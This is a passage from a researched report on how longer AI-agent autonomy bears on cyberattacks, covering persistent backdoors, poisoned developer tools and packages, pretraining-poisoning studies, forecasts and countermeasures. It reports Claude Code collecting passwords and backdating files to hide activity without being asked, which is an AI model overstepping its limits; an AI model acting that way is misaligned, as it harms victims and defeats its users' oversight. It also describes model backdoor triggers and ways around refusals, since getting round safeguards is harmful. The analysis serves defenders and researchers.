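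*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage, and the same for North Koreans who had taken IT jobs at the companies they were infiltrating. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, which they hid on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median to intruders who stay hidden for longer, often on devices like these.

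These figures cover only discovered intrusions, so the longest stays may be missing. They also predate the agent attacks of autumn 2026, and Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. They are a baseline for judging later years.

METR's time horizons measure the work a task requires, not elapsed time, and a hidden backdoor needs very little work. An attacker who spent five minutes a week checking one for 122 days would work for about an hour and a half in all, but every check has to go well. On METR's curve, a model with a one-hour horizon completes a five-minute task about 81% of the time, so it would get through all 17 weekly checks only about 3% of the time. With a 27-hour horizon, the chance is a little over half. That is a large gain, but it comes from software tests in which nobody is looking for the agent, and agents' reliability on short tasks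 has improved much less in real work.

### Access left in a broken-into system

Creating a persistent backdoor is a short task, and an agent can immediately check whether it worked. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude created a hidden user account on a victim's system before the operator reviewed its work. Anthropic also found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams for longer operations, so Claude's role may have ended before those operations began.

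NDTV reports that the server holding exploit_agent, the system that broke into websites unattended, also held scripts for installing webshells and removing those of rival attackers. An intruder has good reason to remove rivals' webshells, since a careless rival may alert the website's owner. But an ordinary program can do both jobs, so the scripts aren't evidence that an agent did either.

Criminals had automated much of this without agents. Some gangs specialise in breaking in and pass the access to a second gang, which might deploy ransomware. According to Kutscher, the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first gang increasingly installs the second gang's tools during the initial infection.

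Agents have made more difference to record-keeping. In the espionage campaign, Claude's running notes on each attack let another operator take over the attack or resume it after a break. In May 2026 Google described a suspected Chinese group that had connected an attack agent to a memory system, which kept a lasting record of the target's exposed computers. The agent used this record to decide which tool to try next. The group's targets included a Japanese technology company.

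Such records can keep an attack going far longer than any one session. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes how one person used Claude Code to break into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Investigators recovered records of 34 sessions, in which 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands. Claude Code reloaded a file containing the attacker's instructions at the start of every session. In later sessions, it collected password data and altered file dates to hide its activity, although the attacker had not asked for either.

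The attack lasted about seven weeks, but the model never had to work alone for long because the person gave it a new instruction after about every five commands. Saved notes and the person's persistence kept the attack going.

Saved notes also preserve mistakes. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, describes an attacker whose agents shared a stored record of their targets. The record wrongly listed a successful break-in. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, yet the system kept assigning agents work that depended on the false entry. Each failed test would have given alert defenders another chance to detect the attack.

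The same attacker did better against a Chinese district government, leaving webshells on its servers and then adding an account with extra privileges to the office software. That account could have survived a clean-up that removed only the webshells.

Two other cases come closer to agents maintaining long-term access. Cisco Talos found a Chinese-speaking criminal group that used AI tools to gain and keep access to web servers. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) describes an agent that Hunt.io found in July 2026 exploring the ministry's network without supervision. The attackers had a remote-control program ready on their own server. But exploring a network is an early stage of an intrusion, and the evidence covers only a few days.

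With a longer time horizon, an agent could maintain a backdoor without the human help this still requires. If a software update closed the backdoor, the agent could work out what had happened and quietly open another. It could also decide to do nothing for a month, which requires the kind of judgment that models have been slowest to acquire. No published case shows either behavior, and both remain mostly projections because current attack frameworks are still too noisy to stay hidden for long.

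The lack of cases is weak reassurance. Check Point Research notes that every operation in its digest was exposed by the attackers' mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, and none by the victims' own defences.

### Tampering with the tools developers trust

A backdoor in a developer's tools can outlast a clean-up, because the tools may reinstall it. The suspected North Korean group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE used this technique against cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe in 2026. Its fake recruiters invited employees to online meetings and persuaded them to run a "diagnostic" script, which gave the group its initial access.

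From there the group reached the companies' internal code repositories. It changed the settings for Claude Code so that starting the assistant also downloaded a backdoor called SOMBERMEME. KIberblick's *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026) explains that any colleague who copied the project and opened it with Claude Code then downloaded the malware without knowing it. The group also named its stolen-access tokens after Microsoft's Copilot assistant to make them look routine.

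Cleaning the first employee's laptop would not have removed this backdoor. The company would have had to notice a small change in a file that developers rarely read. Tenable, a security company, points out that such files are an unusually good hiding place because reviewers trust them, the software acts on them automatically, and the AI model treats their contents as instructions.

The settings ran a download, and as far as the reports show, Claude made none of the attackers' decisions. A model with a one-minute time horizon would have worked just as well for the group. The attack worked because developers had given a coding assistant permission to act on their machines.

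Other attackers have spread the same technique automatically. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a worm that used stolen access to add malicious settings for four coding tools to every repository its victim could change. In June 2026 it reached 73 of Microsoft's repositories. In April and May, a group that is probably North Korean sent fake coding tests to developers at almost 100 organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto*, opening the project installed a fake extension that restarted the malware whenever a Mac or Linux user reopened the code editor.

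Attackers also tamper with the tools before developers download them. On 29 October 2026, a doctored version of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours to users of the code editor Cursor. It set up a hidden connection that survived restarts and let the attacker log in later. Cursor says at most 5,000 people were affected. A bug in the malware kept the login from working on many Macs, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026).

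On 17 November someone published two poisoned versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents that developers download about 190,000 times a month. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the package worked normally while it collected passwords and keys. After the package index blocked the first version, the attacker uploaded a second that was harder to spot. The code also tried to request new access keys from cloud services, so replacing the stolen passwords may not be enough to shut the attacker out.

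Poisoned packages can do lasting harm even when researchers catch them quickly. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers detected one on 8 October, about 11 minutes after its release. At its usual rate of 12,000 downloads a week, it would have been downloaded about 13 times before detection. But the package carried a worm that used stolen publishing rights to poison its victims' own packages. Under some conditions, the worm would also wipe a victim's files if the victim cancelled a stolen key, the step that would normally end the attacker's access.

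With longer autonomy, an agent could maintain a useful package for months, answer its users' questions and add the backdoor only once many companies depended on it. It could do this for a hundred packages at once. There is no published evidence that anyone has done so. The clearest sign that attackers use AI is in how they disguise their packages. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon linked a surge in poisoned open-source packages to a North Korean group and found that generative AI was changing what such packages look like.

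The effect is easier to see on the victims' side. An agent that runs overnight with access to code, passwords and cloud services gives an attacker a much better place to hide than an assistant that answers one question at a time. Companies will grant more of that access as agents become able to finish longer tasks.

### Backdoors trained into a model

An attacker can also put a backdoor in the model itself. The model behaves normally until a particular trigger, such as a phrase, appears in its input, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. To plant the backdoor, the attacker publishes documents online and hopes that a developer collects them as training data. Restarting a computer or changing passwords does not remove the backdoor, because every copy of the model contains it.

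In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's data. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which becomes impractical as models grow.

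For the largest model, 0.1% of the data would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person with a chatbot could write 250 in an afternoon.

But a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is a nuisance and does not give an attacker access to a computer. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

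A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server when it met the trigger. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so a single backdoor would give lasting and adjustable access.

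| Model size | Success when the trigger occurs naturally | Success when the attacker must plant the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The natural trigger was a company's name in a file path, which the agent would come across on that company's machines without further work by the attacker. The percentages are the share of requests for which the agent issued the harmful command in at least one of 32 tries. The success rate for a single try is lower, though 92.7% implies an average of at least about 8%. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well on ordinary tests as unpoisoned models.

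The backdoor therefore survived clean training, and it worked better in larger models. But at 0.1%, the poisoned text came to about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much as the 250 documents in the earlier study. The trigger still worked occasionally in the largest model at about 500,000 tokens, close to the earlier amount. Because all three models trained on the same amount of text, the experiment can't show whether a fixed number of documents would also be enough for this more complicated behaviour in a model trained on far more text.

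Both are laboratory studies of models far smaller than the leading ones. Hu and colleagues also assume that the poisoned documents get into the training data, although a developer may filter them out.

A longer time horizon barely helps an attacker plant such a backdoor, which already takes very little work, but it matters once the poisoned model is in use. The researchers counted 32 tries because a working agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. An agent that works for a day opens far more files than one that works for five minutes, so it has more chances to encounter the trigger and more time to do damage before anyone checks its work.

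### AI that looks for backdoors

Defenders can use long-running agents too, and these are well suited to finding hidden intruders, because the signs are usually weak and scattered over months of records that nobody has time to read. The security company ReliaQuest reports that its AI agent linked many seemingly unrelated alerts in a customer's network into one incident, which human researchers then confirmed. The alerts came from what it believes is a new Chinese group, which had left webshells on an ageing web server. Each copy of the webshell was unique, which defeats signature matching. ReliaQuest sells this agent and has an interest in publicising its successes, but AI plausibly has an advantage at this task. Mistakes also matter less for defenders, because a false lead wastes some of their agent's time, while an intruder's agent that makes a mistake may lose its access.

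AI review of code and settings has a more mixed record. An AI reviewer could read every settings file in a project, including the ones people skip. But ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes a poisoned add-on for coding assistants that three automated security services had passed. The add-on was part of a campaign that had spread to 487 public repositories by 26 November 2026. The add-ons mostly did what their users expected, which makes the harmful part harder to notice.

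Udinmwen reports that Amazon has also seen attackers begin to probe AI-based code systems. A coding assistant is a particularly risky reviewer because opening a project to inspect its settings can be enough to run them. It would have to review the project on an isolated machine, with the project's own settings switched off.

Poisoned models are even harder to check. A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance, and ordinary performance tests did not reveal the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted.

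How long a company keeps its records may be the main limit on what an agent can trace in its network. Kutscher warns that many organisations keep them for only 90 days. If such a company discovers a spy after 122 days, the first month's records are gone, so no agent can use them to work out how the spy got in.

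## How far ahead can the growth be projected?

If the time horizon keeps doubling at the pace METR measured in November 2026, the best public models will have even odds of completing tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, a year later. At the slower pace of 2019 to early 2025, they would reach about 90 hours. These projections are for software tasks that can be scored quickly, and they don't convert directly into successful attacks. An attack can fail at any step, and a failure may alert the target.

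### The arithmetic

The projection uses one formula:

h = h₀ × 2^(m / D)

Here h₀ is the current horizon, m is the number of months ahead and D is the doubling time in months. Kinniment and colleagues measured a horizon of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would double 3.3 times in twelve months, a tenfold increase.

| Doubling time | May 2027 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
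|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 49 hours | 89 hours | 290 hours |
| 3.6 months | 86 hours | 272 hours | 2,700 hours |
| 2 months | 216 hours | 1,700 hours | 110,000 hours |

The 7-month row assumes that the fast growth since 2024 was temporary and that the older pace returns. The 3.6-month row assumes that whatever sped growth up keeps working equally well. The 2-month row assumes that public models will match the recent pace inside Anthropic and that test scores convert directly into task length. Its last entry, about 55 working years, mainly shows that a small change in the doubling time can quickly make the projection meaningless.

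All three rows assume steady exponential growth. METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which eventually rises faster than an exponential. It rejected an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it had seen no slowdown. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so the data could not rule out a later plateau.

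An error in the starting point affects the projection less than an error in the pace. ErnestScribbler found that every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would put the true starting point anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that shifts the date of any milestone by about four months. Projections based on doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months differ threefold after one year and ninefold after two.

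The past year's data don't show which pace is right. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes. Growth from there to 27 hours means a doubling every 5.1 months, and at that pace the horizon would reach about 140 hours in November 2027. The doubling time would be 3.7 months if Opus 4.5's true horizon was at the bottom of METR's range, and 10.4 months if it was at the top.

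### How earlier forecasts fared

In late 2025, when the longest horizon METR had measured was 2 hours 42 minutes, an informal poll asked its staff what the figure would be at the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. One reader objected that these forecasts were far above the trend. By November 2026 the figure was 27 hours, so both averages had favored the correct outcome. The staff had also foreseen the measurement problem, giving only about 60% odds that METR would have a comparable number to report.

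On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, published a median forecast that AI agents' time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a one-in-five chance each to less than 15 hours and more than 40. A few weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. Cotra called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that models would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if horizons that long could be measured.

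The January forecast was much closer to November's result than the revised one. The comparison is not quite fair to the revised forecast, because METR had to use new tasks and tested only public models. Still, the revision relied heavily on a single measurement with a range of 5 to 66 hours, as Cotra acknowledged, and a measurement that uncertain is a poor reason to change the projected trend.

The original *AI 2027* scenario overshot by more. Naam recalls in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it had models completing, by now, tasks that take people months. The scenario has since been revised. The two forecasts that stayed close to the measured trend did well, but this one assumed a rapid take-off.

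### Reasons to expect faster growth

The main argument for a steeper curve is that AI now speeds up the research that improves AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled to infer how much faster the company's researchers must be working.

A model's capability depends on computing power and on the quality of the methods that use it. Growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up, so better methods must account for all of it. Cotra estimates that they would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, a simple economic model gives

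rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. If each better model speeds up work on the next, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

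A survey at OpenAI suggests a much smaller gain. The company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team can do as much with agents as the whole team did without them, agents have multiplied its labour by about 1.7. Cotra's formula gives 1.4 for the answer about computing power. The researchers may have understated what agents are worth because they were reluctant to give up colleagues, and Anthropic may be further ahead. But 1.7 is still far below 10, and neither number was measured directly.

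METR's researchers saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to another 12 months of progress at Anthropic. According to Infobae, they said their view of the obstacles had changed several times during the assessment and that they had no confidence in this conclusion.

Forecasters have moved towards faster growth anyway. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at a little below 50%, and worries that some people now treat that outcome as the baseline. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, on a "reasonable chance" of a catastrophe within six months. The magazine calls such short timelines an outlier and reports that most people who worry about extreme risks still expect them to be a few years away.

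### Reasons to expect slower growth

When agents speed up only some tasks, the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If agents did 80% of a research project instantly and people did the other 20% at the old speed, the project would still take a fifth as long as before. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned in September that tasks which are hard to automate could slow progress as they take up more of its researchers' time. OpenAI added that computing power could become a tighter limit once other bottlenecks ease. Between January and August, agents took on more of the coding and experiments, but researchers rarely gave them high-level planning.

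Computing power may also limit reinforcement learning, the training method behind the recent gains. When companies began to use it on a large scale, it took up a small part of their computing budget, so they could increase it many times over without buying many more chips. They can't repeat that once it takes up a large part. There is evidence that the limit is not yet close. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl point out in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs. They infer that developers still have more techniques to find and that improvement is more likely to continue than to level off.

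Part of the fast growth may have been easier to achieve than it looked. The steepest growth on record, from GPT-4o's 5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 57, was mostly in the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI. A trend line that includes this growth will be too steep for models that already handle tasks of several hours.

The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on a fourth test, which gave models no outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

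Saturated tests hide growth without slowing it, and replacing them with longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. For 50 tasks of 270 hours, the same calculation gives 27,000 hours and more than eight million dollars. Even if the 3.6-month projection comes true, METR may therefore be unable to confirm it the way it confirmed the earlier part of the curve.

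### From task length to a whole attack

Even a correct projection of task length would leave the success rate of attacks uncertain. An attack on AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. If every step must succeed and each has the same chance p, the attack succeeds with probability p³². An agent that notices and repairs some of its mistakes is much more likely to succeed.

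| Success at each step | Whole chain, no repairs | Whole chain, four in five mistakes repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 94% |
| 95% | 19% | 73% |
| 90% | 3% | 52% |

The ability to recover from mistakes can matter more than the accuracy of each step. An agent that gets 90% of its steps right and fixes most of its mistakes does better than one that gets 95% right and fixes none. But an agent can fix a mistake only if it learns that something went wrong and the mistake does no lasting damage. It can see that it mistyped a command and try again, but it doesn't learn that a login has alerted the security team, and it can't undo the alert.

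METR's curve can't show which case applies. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for the 32 steps, or 37.5 minutes each on average. The attack can be treated as a single 20-hour task or as 32 separate short tasks that must all succeed. With the steepness from the Claude Opus 4.5 example, the two methods give very different answers.

| Time horizon | As one 20-hour task | As 32 separate short tasks |
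|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 54% | 3% |
| 89 hours | 70% | 17% |
| 272 hours | 82% | 39% |

The first method overestimates what a model can do on a defended network, because METR's tasks include no opponent and rarely penalize mistakes. The second method underestimates what a model can do if the steps in a range are similar, because a model that can do most of them can probably do the rest.

The two methods give different estimates of how much a tenfold longer horizon would help. Under the first method, success on a 20-hour attack would rise from about half to four-fifths. Under the second, it would rise about twelvefold, but only to 39%. A longer horizon would also let models attempt attacks that are now too long for them, but no cyber range yet tests models on such attacks.

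### Trying again

An attacker can often repeat a failed attack. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. This holds only if the attempts are independent, meaning that a failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt.

In a real network, a defender who notices a failed attempt may close the flaw, reset passwords or take the machine offline. Suppose each failed attempt has a fixed chance of ending the campaign this way.

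| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Overall chance of success in up to ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

With good detection, then, an attacker who needs one particular company gains little from retrying. Retries also help less than expected if the model keeps failing for the same reason. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed the mixed ones half the time, its average success rate would be 50%. Ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed 99.9% of the time, but ten attempts by GPT-5 would solve only about two-thirds of the tasks, because retries would not help with the ones it always fails. An attacker who notices the repeated failures can change the model or the scaffold, or give the agent a hint.

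An attacker can also try other companies. An agent that has a 90% chance of getting each of 32 steps right and corrects no mistakes succeeds in only 3.4% of attempts. If it tries 100 companies, it has a 97% chance of getting into at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. They are closer to independent than repeated attempts on one company, since one company's security team does not usually see what happens at another. They are not completely independent, because many companies use the same security software, whose maker can block a technique everywhere after catching it once.

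A 50% horizon can matter more to an attacker than to an employer. A company that gives an agent 100 tasks has to find and redo the 50 that fail. An attacker who tries 100 companies can ignore the 50 failures and learns at once which logins worked. This advantage disappears for a spy who needs one ministry's files without setting off an alarm.

### What forecasters expect of attacks

The most precise official forecast is *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which Britain's NCSC published in May 2025. The NCSC wrote that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved. On the British government's scale of probability terms, "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35%, so the forecast gives such attacks a higher probability than the word suggests in ordinary use.

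The NCSC's forecast has held up well so far, since people still chose the targets and made the main decisions in the documented intrusions. The NCSC also judged it highly likely that skilled criminals would adapt commercial penetration-testing tools and offer them as a service, and the spread of ARTEX, which has a paid version, came close to that. It expected AI to shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation, which fits exploit_agent's attacks on newly patched software.

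The 2025 assessment is weakest on who would benefit. It forecast that only highly capable states would get the full potential of AI in advanced operations before 2027. That may still be true of the most advanced attacks, but a South Korean gang used ARTEX against more than 90 organisations, and in AISI's tests, public models with their safeguards switched off took over a hardened network for $168.

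The NCSC's later statements are more urgent. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extends its projections to 2028. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency judged that AI was highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale, but unlikely to change their goals. By December 2026, it had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

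The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, sees a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. He attributes it to old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit in bulk. This forecast does not depend on further growth in task length, because the models behind the autumn's ARTEX attacks were already good enough.

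In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly called on executives to act. In the NCSC's *The AI shift in cyber risk*, they wrote that AI would fundamentally change attack and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They named no event that would show whether they were right, so the statement can't be tested as a forecast.

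Google's main forecast for 2026 proved partly right. Google Cloud's *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026* says that its contributors avoid "crystal ball" predictions and work from trends they already see. Virtualization Review's *Google Cloud Predicts AI-Driven Cyber Threat Surge in 2026* (2025) reports the main forecast, that attackers would move from experimenting with AI to using it routinely and would apply it throughout their campaigns. By Google's own later account, attackers did begin using AI routinely, but they applied it throughout their campaigns only in part, since the autonomous systems Google found mostly went no further than the break-in.

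In November 2026, Google's analysts expected simple attacks to run with almost no human involvement within one to three months, or by mid-February 2027 at the latest. They expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, or by mid-May 2027 at the latest. This forecast conflicts with the NCSC's 2025 judgment only if the NCSC meant its judgment to cover 2027 itself.

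## What could stop longer autonomy from leading to more damage?

Basic security has the best record of limiting damage, because attackers who use agents still mostly get in through old weaknesses. Keeping strong models away from attackers delays them by months at best, and falling prices shorten the delay. Patches protect only computers whose owners install them, and many owners take weeks to do so or never do.

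### Restricting access to strong models

An AI company can delay releasing a model it considers dangerous. Fortune reported that Anthropic did this with Mythos in April 2026 because it feared misuse. The benefit lasts only until a rival releases a comparable model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview's first result on AISI's simulated company network.

Once a model is on sale, the company can refuse harmful requests and ban the people who make them. Bans have interrupted some attackers, including a Chinese group that Google banned before it had finished designing an attack framework with Gemini. Refusals are easier to get around, since an attacker can split an intrusion into small tasks that look harmless, as the 2025 espionage group did with Claude. A banned attacker can also come back under another name. ITmedia's *未知の脆弱性をAIが暴き出す Googleが警告する「完全自律型サイバー攻撃時代」の幕開け* reports that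 criminals automate sign-up, including the puzzles and text-message checks meant to keep bots out, and run many anonymous accounts at once.

Other attackers steal access to AI models. In the worst cases that Mandiant handled in 2026, fraudulent charges reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse, Help Net Security reports. One botnet, a network of hijacked computers, used leaked credentials to send millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before someone revoked the credentials. That is long enough for a serious attack, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over AISI's Zero Energy network in less than a day. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards for that test, which a thief with a stolen key can't do. But the underground shops that resell stolen access also offer jailbroken models, whose safeguards someone has already bypassed.

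### How far open-weight models lag

Refusals and bans stop working once a model's weights are public. Some protection remains because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about seven months in AISI's network tests. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model seven months behind has about a quarter of the leading models' horizon, or roughly 7 hours when the best publicly available models reach 27.

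After two serious flaws in the programming language PHP were disclosed in October 2026, the security company Hacktron measured how long models took to adapt a working exploit to a new target. According to its *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, leading models did it in hours and the open models it tested never managed it. Hacktron expects this gap to narrow. If the seven-month lag holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra, which took over Zero Energy, by about April 2027.

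The Chinese lab Moonshot tried to make its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before release by removing hacking material from its training data and practice environments, while keeping its general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts. The Next Web put the predecessor's score at 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the gain over the predecessor. Much of a model's hacking skill apparently comes from general coding ability, which Moonshot could not remove without making the product worse.

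The filtered model failed twice as often, on 19% of the test instead of 9.5%. If its error rate on each step of an attack also doubled, a long attack would be much less likely to succeed than the ten-point drop suggests. But people who download the weights can train the model further, and could in principle add back what Moonshot left out. ITPro reports that Britain's NCSC has already seen Russian hackers adapt and retrain open-source models.

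Moonshot argues that open weights also help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The Chinese government has proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, but according to AsiaOne, the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

### Falling prices

Google counts the price of the best models among attackers' main barriers, but that price is falling. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs fall much faster. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

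If attacks became cheaper at the average rate, the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed for Zero Energy would fall to about $13 after one year and $1 after two. A model that costs ten times as much as a worker would cost the same after 11 months, so scam gangs that now find forced labour cheaper than AI would also reconsider soon.

Epoch AI's estimate comes from benchmarks, however, and holds performance fixed. An attacker needs the newest model to break into a well-defended company. That model is expensive when it comes out, and a longer attack uses more tokens. Cheaper models mostly help attackers who go after many weak targets, and price was already a small obstacle for them. Defenders also benefit from the price cuts.

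### More flaws and faster exploits

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined the flaws that software makers and researchers disclosed from January 2025 to August 2026, and how many of them attackers exploited. Monthly disclosures more than doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Exploitation also rose, but from a very low level. Attackers exploited one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

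| Monthly average | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that attackers exploited | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days among them | 8 | 11 |

Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was public, even if the maker already knew about it. It counted 22 in August 2026, but if the eight months through August averaged 11, the first seven averaged a little over nine, barely more than in 2025. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026) quotes Google's warning that with numbers this small, a vendor's disclosure schedule or a single attack campaign can change a month's total. The August count is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

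The growth in n-days is more convincing. Subtracting the zero-days from the totals leaves about 2.5 exploited n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026. Google's analysts think attackers may find it easier to have AI tools study patches and published details of a flaw than to look for new flaws. The exploit_agent system, which Google found later, worked this way.

Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the number of zero-days has grown slowly either because AI is still poor at finding important new flaws or because governments and brokers are using AI to find them and keeping quiet. He considers the second explanation less likely. At least one case fits neither explanation neatly. In May 2026, Google reported a zero-day exploit that a criminal group had probably developed with AI. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* says that the group had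 planned to use it in a mass attack and that Google stopped the plan. The flaw let attackers bypass the second login step in a widely available administration tool. ITmedia explains that it came from a contradiction in the program's logic, which ordinary scanners tend to miss.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs about 70% of websites. In August 2026 researchers at the security company Calif found two critical flaws in it with the help of an AI model, although a person decided where to look. The flaws, called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker crash a site, read its memory or, in some setups, take control of the server, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that a few of PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years but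 had not seen it as urgent. PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

The maintainers planned to release the fix at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reports that Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working the evening before. About eight hours later, ten hours before the release, Fastly saw the first scanning tool named after the flaws. Somebody already knew of the flaws by 17 October, when Amazon's decoy computers recorded an attempted attack. Irei (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation limited access to their sites as a precaution. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws.

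Millions of attack attempts followed, but three weeks later ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly at Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. Some experts now think the industry overestimated the threat. Unit 42 also withdrew its claim that an attack on a European government body had used the flaws, according to Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026).

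The exploit is hard to use because it corrupts a server's memory, and the layout of that memory depends on the exact version of PHP and the programs running with it. Hacktron says an exploit built for one server rarely works on another. This is probably why so many of the exploits people posted online failed.

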